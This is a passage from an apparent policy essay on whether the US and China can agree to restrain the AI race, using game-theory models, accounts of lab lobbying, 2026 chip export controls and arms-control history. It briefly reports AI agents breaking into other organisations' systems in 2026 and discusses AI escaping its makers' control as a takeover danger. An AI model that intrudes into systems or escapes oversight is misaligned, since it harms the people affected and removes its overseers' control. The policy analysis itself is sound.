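| After adding the benefits of deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: AI with unintended goals takes over, whoever controls it misuses it, a frightened rival starts a war, repeated disruptions bring society down, or people gradually hand over power to machines. Teaching AI systems to do as their makers intend would remove only the first. They give no probabilities, but if each danger independently had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. They note that some of the dangers may offset each other. They add that if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the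 next replaces it.

The second change reflects doubt about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. A country might dominate rivals whose AI was fifteen levels behind its own, but not rivals only one level behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with the numbers in the third row, racing still never does worse than holding back, and does better if the rival races. Only the last step produces a stag hunt, and that step comes close to assuming that cooperation will succeed.

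They could have reached a stag hunt more directly. They reduce the value of a joint race because of the dangers but not the value of a lone advance, even though a country that advances alone can also lose control. Taking one point off the lone advance in the third row gives 3 for restraint and 2 for advancing alone, which is a stag hunt. A lone racer may be able to take more care, however, and then the size of the remaining risk matters, as in the example with *p* and *s*.

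They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing may persuade the rival to race. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that the race may not have started. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not, at least in public, act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. As evidence that Washington wasn't consistently racing either, they cite its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The tightening of export controls in November 2026 weakens that evidence.

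How much a country expects to gain from restraint also depends on what it thinks its rival intends. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States to reassure Beijing that it won't use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders thought it would, they might cut corners on safety, invade Taiwan, or build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. In the example, reassurance raises the share China expects to keep if both countries hold back, without reducing American capability.

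Danger can also produce restraint without an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. The threat works only if both sides already believe in it, and it may weaken as better algorithms reduce the need for large data centres that an enemy can hit. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only remaining option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided whether the policy is wise.

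### Why rivals might race despite the danger

David Tan reached a much gloomier conclusion in a model that he first circulated in December 2025 and later revised as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Two countries compete to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, the system is safe with probability π, and an unsafe system does damage *D* to each country. If the winner takes all, the two countries can expect:

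- the one that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- the one that waits: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. A country prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system costs 10 and is worth 60, it has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe does 100 in damage to each country. The expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 for going first and −50 for letting the rival go first. Both countries expect to lose, but each would rather be first. The same holds for any system worth between 20 and 120, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". If the damage doubles to 200, the region grows to between 20 and 220.

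Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack survives, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The contrast arises partly because, in his setup, a nuclear state that waits faces a rival that is also waiting, while a country that delays deploying AI faces a rival that is about to deploy it.

Tan's comparison leaves out the option of neither country deploying. If a joint halt is worth zero to each, then with a prize of 60 both would prefer it to going first, which is worth −30. The suicide region is then a stag hunt in which both countries are stuck in the bad outcome. Both would be better off with a joint halt at every prize in the region, so when greater danger widens the region, it also creates more cases in which a deal would be worth having. But Tan's model shows that fear alone won't stop them from deploying, since each will still deploy if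 it expects the other to.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan does. It finds that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan explains this difference in a similar way, since the paper models the choice before a race begins and he models a race already under way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

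The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whether or not a country joins the race. Suppose a rival racing alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but two hurried rivals have a 50 percent chance. Waiting then has an expected value of −30. Joining the race gives an even chance of winning a prize that is safe only half the time, which is worth 15 on average. Subtracting 50 for the danger and 10 for the system leaves −45. Waiting is better, and its advantage grows with the damage a catastrophe would do.

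Danger can also speed up a race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If an unsafe system would cause damage of 100, a country that gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent expects 10 less damage if it goes first. That benefit covers the whole cost of the system, so the country would race for even the smallest prize. If the damage were 200, the benefit would be 20. Bessent's claim that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models follows this reasoning.

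For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable accident) would end a race by itself. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents may have raised governments' estimates of the danger, but on his account that makes a difference only if governments then change the rewards for winning.

One such change is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a share of about 45 percent would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries combined. But the guarantee would be least reliable when the countries most needed it, because a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share.

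### Loss of control, terrorism and accidental war

Governments that talk about the dangers of AI may have different ones in mind, and these call for different agreements.

| Danger | How it arises | What could reduce it | What the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Either country's most advanced system escapes its makers | Limits on development | Some or all of its lead |
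| **Terrorist misuse** | A group steals, copies or downloads a capable model | Better security and limits on releasing models | Little, since keeping models secure also protects a lead |
| **Accidental war** | Automated systems misread a crisis or leave too little time to think | Human control of weapons, and hotlines | Little, unless faster weapons win battles |

Of the three dangers, loss of control is the best reason to give up a race one expects to win, because it does the most to make winning dangerous. Terrorism is a reason to stop capable models from spreading. Brundage and Werner warn that as the United States and China advance, others will find it easier to copy their systems, and someone could use one to design a new pathogen. The two countries could work together to prevent this while competing as hard as ever. Their interests differ, though, because limits on release would hurt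 a country more if its companies gain customers by publishing their models.

Rules on how AI is used can reduce the risk of accidental war, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes such a war more likely by speeding up military automation and making the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack.

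The American and Chinese governments have both mentioned all three dangers at some point, but not with equal conviction. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions deliberate misuse and problems of control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, from the same year, calls for AI to remain under human control and for joint action against its use by terrorists. In January 2025 Trump spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner take as a sign he understands the danger of losing control. But Rendall and colleagues quote his more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and think his administration has shown little concern about that danger.

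The US and Chinese governments' public statements agree most on the danger of accidental war. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and according to Bessent, Trump and Xi in 2026 extended the principle to major military operations. The country leading in AI can also reduce this danger without giving up much of its lead.

### Easy promises

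That pattern is open to the objection from Downs and colleagues that such agreements are shallow. If neither army meant to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, a promise not to do so is closer to harmony than to cooperation, and we can't infer from it whether fear can produce a verified limit on development. The promise may still constrain a weaker state to some extent. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and suspect that states losing ground would find automation attractive.

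The temptation to cheat keeps agreements shallow, however, and a shared danger directly reduces it. In the example with two equal countries, advancing alone is worth 0.4 more than restraint when the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, 0.1 more when it is 40 percent, and less than restraint when it is above 50 percent. A very high chance of catastrophe could therefore make a deep agreement possible without punishment for cheating, as long as the two sides trusted each other. With a lower chance, the agreement would still need inspectors who could detect a breakout within the response window.

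### Bargaining over a long future

Fearon made a different objection in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, but the terms will also last longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

The longer a treaty would last, the more a government can gain by holding out for a larger share of the benefits. Suppose a treaty would produce benefits worth 10 a year until a fixed date, and two governments disagree over which gets 6 and which gets 4. A government can accept 4 a year now, or hold out for a year and then get 6 a year. If the treaty would end in two years, accepting is worth 8 and holding out is worth 6. If it would end in twenty, accepting is worth 80 and holding out is worth 114. Both governments can make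 the same calculation, and there is no treaty while both hold out.

Shared danger makes it riskier to delay a treaty, but a government may still hold out for better terms. If each year without a treaty carried a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroyed everything, a government sure that its rival would give way after a year would still do better to wait. The chance would have to be almost 30 percent a year before accepting the worse terms became the better choice. A government less sure of its rival would accept them at a lower level of risk. Two countries may therefore both want an AI treaty and still spend years arguing about whose data centres should close first, particularly if each thinks the other is more afraid.

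### Do leaders believe in the danger?

Axelrod and Keohane call perceptions "always significant and often decisive". In the example with *p* and *s*, two equals both prefer restraint only if each puts the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. If Washington puts it at 60 percent and Beijing at 30, Beijing will want to advance, and Washington's greater fear will not produce a deal. Even if both put it at 60 percent, each may race because it thinks the other is less worried.

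Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see one benefit in this, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to start a war to prevent it. But such a government will also underestimate the risk of losing control. In a 2025 essay, Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

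Expert opinion would not settle the matter for a sceptical minister. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Such a system might be weak or easy to stop, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues also quote another researcher, who concludes that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

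Leaders who accept that the danger is real may still decide to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials who see defeat as intolerable could accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". What officials believe about the rival then matters as much as what they believe about the technology, and some of their information comes from people with a stake in what they conclude. According to Rendall and colleagues, the technology industry has done much of the lobbying to promote the claim that China is racing to superintelligence.

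## How competition between AI companies affects what governments will sign

Companies that help persuade officials that China is racing to superintelligence may also affect which agreements those officials will sign. This idea combines two claims. The first is that each frontier lab fears losing customers to competitors if it slows down alone. The second is that labs can use lobbying, campaign money and technical advice to persuade a government to adopt their aims. People often treat these as a single claim when they say that industry drives the race, but either could be true without the other.

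| | Companies have little influence on the government | Companies have a lot of influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Little rivalry** | The government decides for its own reasons | A comfortable company may block rules, or shape them to suit itself |
| **Intense rivalry** | The government can impose a limit that no company would adopt alone | Companies may ask for a limit that binds everyone, or block one that would hurt them more than their competitors |

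The United States probably belongs in the bottom right cell, where companies could make a treaty either easier or harder to reach.

### Whose preferences a government represents

Andrew Moravcsik gave the domestic strand of liberalism its best-known statement in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997). His theory has three assumptions.

1. Individuals and private groups are the basic actors in politics. They organise to get what they want, and some have far more influence than others.
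2. A state represents some part of its society, and officials define the national interest by what that part wants.
3. What a state does abroad depends on how its aims fit with those of other states.

Realists usually take a state's goals as given and explain its behaviour by its power. Moravcsik first asks what the state is trying to achieve and who at home set that goal. On his account, two countries facing the same capability gap could behave quite differently, and one country could change its policy even if the gap stayed the same.

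He divides the theory into versions, two of which match the two claims about AI companies. Commercial liberalism looks at who gains and who loses from a policy, so it covers rivalry between labs. Republican liberalism looks at whose demands the political system represents, so it covers their influence. (The remaining version concerns national identity and values.)

Influence matters most when a few people bear the cost of a policy and many share the benefit. Suppose a cap on training would cost three labs $10 billion each and reduce risks worth $200 to each of 300 million citizens. The citizens would gain $60 billion, twice what the labs would lose. But each lab would have good reason to hire lobbyists with $10 billion at stake, while few citizens would write a letter over $200.

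The theory is easy to misuse, because after almost any decision an analyst can find some group that wanted it. To test the theory, we have to know what the companies wanted before the government acted.

### A negotiation at two tables

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) treats international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with its foreign counterpart and also with the people at home whose approval it needs. The deals those people would accept form that government's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap.

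Suppose two countries are negotiating a pause in training new models. In the first country, a pause costs a lab 2 units a month in postponed sales, plus another 2 in lost customers if a competitor keeps going. The labs can get the legislature to reject any treaty that costs one of them more than 12 units. A treaty that stops only the most advanced lab would cost that lab 4 units a month, so the longest acceptable pause is three months. The two countries can't agree on such a treaty, because its supporters in the second country want a pause of at least four months to make inspections worth the trouble.

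Now suppose the first country makes all its labs pause together. Their customers have nowhere else to go, so each lab loses only 2 a month and can bear a six-month pause. Any pause of four to six months then suits both countries.

| Whom the pause binds in the first country | Monthly cost to a lab | Longest acceptable pause | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced lab | 4 | 3 months | No |
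| All its labs | 2 | 6 months | Yes, at 4 to 6 months |
| All its labs, but labs in a third country take some customers | 3 | 4 months | Only at exactly 4 months |
| All its labs, one of which is in debt, can bear a loss of only 6, and can block the treaty | 2 | 3 months | No |

Moving from the first row to the second removes the effect of domestic rivalry. The last row shows what influence can still do once that effect is gone. The indebted lab blocks a deal that every other lab could accept, and the remedy is a government that can overrule or compensate it.

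A small win-set can also help a negotiator, an idea Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A negotiator who can truthfully say that the legislature will never accept more than four months will probably get four. Both governments therefore have reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and if both do, they may miss a deal that both could have ratified.

Putnam also distinguishes between a government that chooses to break its word and one that can't keep it because its legislature refuses to ratify the agreement. A foreign government can't easily tell in advance which kind it is dealing with. A country that already had a law binding all its labs would be a more credible partner, since its negotiators would be offering what its companies were already doing.

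### When companies would hold back by themselves

The labs in the example always dislike a pause, but Fudenberg and Koh use their model of two competing firms, mentioned earlier, to show when labs might want one.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* in between. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. If that firm goes further, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

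What each firm does depends on how the danger compares with the growth it would give up by keeping pace with safety research. If its rival would keep pace too, that growth is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If its rival would race regardless, it is (1 − *g*)α, which is more. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- When the danger is below the lower figure, the firms race. Neither can rely on the other to hold back.
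- Between the two figures, the firms are in a stag hunt. Racing and holding back are both stable, and both firms prefer holding back.
- Above the higher figure, holding back is stable and a policy of always racing is not.

In the middle range, a firm can't get the better outcome by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. The benefit is also small, because the rival soon catches up and the danger returns.

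A government's task therefore depends on the level of danger. When the danger is low, the government would have to force companies to slow down against their interests. When it is moderate, companies have a reason to ask for a rule, and the rule may only need to assure each company that the others will follow it. When it is high, companies have a reason to slow down even without a rule.

The formulas also imply that sharper competition makes a common rule useful in more cases and doesn't necessarily make companies oppose one. When companies compete for the same customers, β is large, and they gain little from advancing together. Suppose that α is 2, *g* is one half and the danger is constant once companies cross the safety line. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the upper one stays at 1.

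Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A company that also cared about other people's losses would hold back at a lower level of danger, so companies that care only about profit may race when the public would want them to stop.

#### Hidden capabilities

Labs often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model and when it releases it. During the delay, a firm that has promised to hold back can secretly race and build a lead before its rival responds.

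The table uses their figures for profits and discounting, sets β to 1, keeps the danger constant beyond the safety line, and treats one unit of time as a year.

| Chance of disaster in a year beyond the safety line | Stable outcomes without secrecy | Longest delay at which holding back remains stable |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Racing | None |
| 45% | Racing or holding back | 1 month |
| 55% | Racing or holding back | 4 months |
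| 59% | Racing or holding back | 7 months |
| 70% | Holding back | Any |

Firms in this example care very little about profits more than a year away, so the months and percentages are not forecasts. But the example clearly shows that companies can hold back under more secrecy when the danger is greater. Even at the highest level of danger, though, they may still race once capabilities are hidden. If two equal firms each expect the other to race, a firm that slows down alone loses profit and makes nobody safer.

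Outside evaluators who could see what companies have developed internally would shorten this delay, provided their findings reached competitors or a regulator.

### What carries over to countries

Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and some probably do. If neither government can see what the other's labs are doing, restraint should be harder for them, as it is for companies. The problem may be worse between governments, because an army can keep a model secret for years, while a company has to release one to earn money from it.

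Other parts of the model apply poorly to governments. In the model, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it so that they can slow down together. A company can survive sharing its market with an equal, but American officials who believe AI could give one country a decisive advantage would regard waiting for China as a defeat. The model doesn't allow for such an advantage, since a firm that has fallen behind can always catch up if the leader pauses.

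Surprisingly, concern for relative gains can make mutual restraint easier to achieve. If two governments care only about their position relative to each other, so that α and β are equal, they gain nothing from advancing together. The lower boundary then falls to zero, and even a slight danger makes mutual restraint possible. This fits Grieco's formula, in which sensitivity to unequal gains doesn't reduce the value of an equal deal. But the upper boundary doesn't fall, so a race remains as stable as before.

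The biggest difference is that companies are subject to a government. A legislature can order every domestic lab to slow down, fine the ones that don't, and permit cooperation that competition law might otherwise prevent. No authority has such power over Washington and Beijing. A domestic rule can remove one obstacle to a treaty, as in the two-level example, but it doesn't change the rivalry between the two governments.

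### What companies asked for in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, when the American government was preparing an action plan on AI, companies mostly warned against rules that would slow them down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that OpenAI told the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and that Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. That year Congress considered barring the states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the measure in May, but it never became law.

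Industry money also went into elections through Leading the Future, the political action committee mentioned earlier, which made the same argument about China.

By September 2026 several of the same companies were asking for restraint. Amodei published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. This was a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Reuters reported that OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety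 rules that month.

This is what the model would predict if the companies thought they were in the middle range of danger. None of them wants to slow down alone, and each would accept a rule that applied to the others. But a company gives up very little by supporting the idea in public. Amodei's proposals included outside evaluators working inside the labs, and the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Altman had promised to match it. Such a promise is better evidence than an endorsement, because the evaluators could expose something a company would rather hide.

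Other critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. A licensing system that costs each company $100 million a year, for instance, would be a small expense for one with revenue of $50 billion but could keep a newcomer out. Such a rule might still make a treaty easier to reach, since a government would have fewer labs to monitor and persuade, but weaker competition would harm the public.

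#### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

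1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. It does not appoint a common auditor or require a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so competitors may learn little about what it is developing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the reports would have to reach beyond the board to make restraint easier.

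The accord therefore shows that rival companies will accept the same terms, but it is weak evidence that they can accept a costly limit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further line from the text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, every company would face the same audits, and American negotiators could offer China rules that already applied in the United States.

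### The charge that companies hide behind China

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation", Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that companies and politicians use the race with China as an excuse for deregulation. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". If each country removes its rules because others might, all of them end up less safe. He says international coordination shrinks to declarations that nobody can enforce.

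According to Abiri, the belief depends on three assumptions, and all three are false.

Abiri disputes that speed brings a lasting lead, arguing that AI capabilities spread too fast. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

Abiri disputes the claim that regulation slows innovation. He thinks clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He draws partly on research into environmental rules, including a review that found their effects on competitiveness to be generally small.

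Abiri expects AI systems built without safeguards to give a country's enemies better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, then to help with biological weapons, and eventually to escape control. Abiri therefore rejects the claim that winning the AI race without safeguards makes a country safer.

The argument about the lead is weaker than it looks. Test scores, as noted earlier, don't show what China could do without American models to copy. And if a lead lasts only a few months, an official who believes in a decisive advantage will worry more about every month of delay. Research showing that good environmental rules cost companies little suggests that AI companies can live with audits and safety standards. But a cap on training is meant to slow them down, so the research doesn't show how much a cap would hurt them.

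Abiri also says the belief survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may be true, but a warning can be correct even if companies have a selfish reason to repeat it. Many people who gain nothing from weaker AI rules also worry about China, including the American officials who spent 2026 trying to restrict the sales of their own country's most valuable chipmaker.

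The companies' requests of September 2026 are a harder problem for the charge, because OpenAI would have no reason to ask for mandatory rules if China were only an excuse to avoid them. Abiri's supporters could answer that companies ask for rules they expect to shape, or that the companies changed course only after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. We could decide between these answers by watching what companies do when a legislature proposes a specific and costly limit.

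Another test of the charge is whether companies argue for toughness towards China when it would cost them money, and Nvidia did not.

### Who decided on chip sales to China

Nvidia's wish to sell chips to China was widely known long before the government made its decision, which makes chip policy a fairly good test of influence. For a long time the company largely got what it wanted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to get the Trump administration's 2025 ban on sales reversed, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow exports of the H200, an older but still powerful chip. A month later the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors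 Exported to China* (2026).

By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional document cited in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell.

Huang argued mainly on national security grounds that if China could buy slightly older American chips, it would have less reason to develop its own and would stay dependent on the United States. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he largely convinced Trump and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Trump was still making the argument in late November, when he told reporters, "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin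 but offers few results*, 2026). Nvidia cited China as a reason for fewer rules on exports, much as labs had done when arguing for fewer rules on AI models.

The argument could be right, but Trump's acceptance of it isn't evidence that exports delay Chinese chipmaking by more than they help Chinese AI. It does show that a company can influence a government by changing its leader's view of the national interest, as well as by offering money or votes.

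#### The restrictions of November 2026

Other officials wanted tighter controls, above all on Chinese companies that used restricted chips through data centres abroad. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's department stalled each time. A department spokesperson denied one part of their account, that Bessent had confronted Lutnick in a meeting. But Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports Bessent's public complaint that the department had delayed controls on one company for months.

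On 16 November the department issued a new rule. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the department to issue it. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) calls this a policy defeat for Lutnick.

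At first sight, security officials defeated industry. Three facts make the test less clean.

Huang, Nvidia's best advocate, resigned four days before the rule came out, after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of diverting chips to China. American intelligence suspected the executive of spying. China denies this, and Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* notes that the allegations are unproven. The scandal made it harder to defend Nvidia's position in Washington, so we can't tell whether the rule would have come out that month without the scandal.

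Companies were also on both sides. Before approving action on 5 November, Trump called Musk, who supported the controls. Musk's xAI competes with Chinese labs and doesn't sell chips to them. Under the rule, American companies in the five countries also don't need a licence, as long as exporters file monthly reports. A government that acts against a chipmaker may still be influenced by a lab or a cloud provider.

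The rule may cost Nvidia little. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Customers based in China had provided about 8 percent of revenue in the quarter to July. The investment bank Jefferies, however, forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year. A government might not overrule a company in this way during a slump, when lost sales would be harder to replace.

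Some decisions came out of bargaining with China, not lobbying alone. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. A lobbyist for technology firms complained in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) that American companies would end up tracking down ownership records. The department suspended the rule for a year that November. The United States had promised the suspension as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025).

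The frontier labs could not prevent the government from restricting whom they serve, so they have had less success than Nvidia's long campaign might suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to advanced AI models and treated access over the internet as a controlled release. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this departed from official advice that industry had relied on since 2009.

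The decisions suggest that companies affect when the American government acts and whom it exempts more than whether it acts. For eleven months, Nvidia and its allies kept open a market that several cabinet members wanted to narrow. They could no longer do so once those officials had the President's support and the company was in disgrace. Even then, Bessent said older chips needed no further limits.

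Bessent also led the AI safety talks with China. Putnam's theory suggests one reason he might pursue the talks and tighter controls at once. An official who has just tightened controls on China is harder to accuse of weakness, so he may be able to get a safety agreement approved at home when a softer colleague could not. But the controls also give Beijing a grievance to raise in the talks, and widening the range of agreements that could win approval in Washington is of little use if that range shrinks in Beijing.

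Congress and voters also affect what the United States can sign. Both parties in Congress demanded records or testimony about the chip sales. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an analyst who expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres. They might welcome a treaty that slowed construction, which would widen the range of limits on AI that the United States could accept, even as Congress narrowed the range of acceptable deals on chips.

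### Chinese companies and the state

In China the government more clearly leads the AI companies, at least on chips. The American approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. But Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by The Vanguard USA. Nvidia still reportedly sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in one quarter. Even so, the government was willing to hold back its own AI companies, probably to create demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

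This is stronger evidence of state control in China than the November rule is in the United States. China's leading AI companies had an obvious interest in buying, but their government stopped most of the purchases. The companies may still have influence, since they advise officials and employ many of the country's best researchers, and growth increasingly depends on them. They argue their case mostly in private, so outsiders notice when the state overrules them but can easily miss when it gives way.

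Chinese officials also say that they want specialised AI systems that make industries more productive, and that the danger comes from American companies pursuing general superintelligence with little supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times. If that is what China wants, a cap on the largest training runs would set back its companies less than it would American ones. But a government that was behind in AI would have reason to say this whether or not it was true.

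Putnam's theory implies that a government with few domestic groups to satisfy has a larger win-set, the range of agreements it can get approved at home, so Beijing should find it easier to accept a limit and impose it on companies. It also implies that Chinese negotiators have a weaker excuse for refusing terms, because they can't credibly claim that a legislature or an industry lobby would block the deal. American negotiators can make that claim, which may get them better terms.

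State control also makes a Chinese promise harder to trust. The government could order every lab to stop and then secretly order one to restart, and no rival company or court is likely to expose it. American labs watch each other, and their employees can move to a competitor, speak to journalists or testify to Congress. Under the same treaty, inspectors would therefore have to find out more for themselves in China than in the United States.

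## Arms control between equal and unequal powers

Great powers have negotiated over battleships and nuclear weapons since the 1920s, sometimes as equals and sometimes with one side far ahead. Their record offers a rough test of whether parity or a clear lead makes agreement more likely. The United States signed treaties with the Soviet Union although it had difficulty checking Soviet promises for forty years, and it would have the same difficulty checking a Chinese promise on AI.

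| Case | Balance at the time | Who gave up what | How they checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Britain and the United States close, Japan behind; the United States could outbuild both | The United States scrapped the most ships; Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage | Spies and newspapers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
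| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | American monopoly on the atomic bomb | Other countries would accept controls first; the United States would give up its bombs last | An international authority would run the plants and inspect | No agreement |
| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | Large American lead in warheads | Both sides gave up all tests except underground ones | Each side's own instruments | In force |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968** | Five states with nuclear weapons, the rest without | The rest gave up the bomb; the five promised civilian technology and talks on disarmament | International inspectors in the states without weapons | In force, with four nuclear-armed states outside it |
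| **SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972** | Soviet lead in missile launchers, American lead in warheads | Both froze their launchers and gave up nationwide missile defence | Satellites | The freeze ran out in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Overall parity, with a Soviet lead in the missiles concerned | The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, the United States 846 | Inspectors on site, and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
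| **New START, 2010** | Parity | Each side accepted the same ceiling | Inspectors on site until 2020, and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

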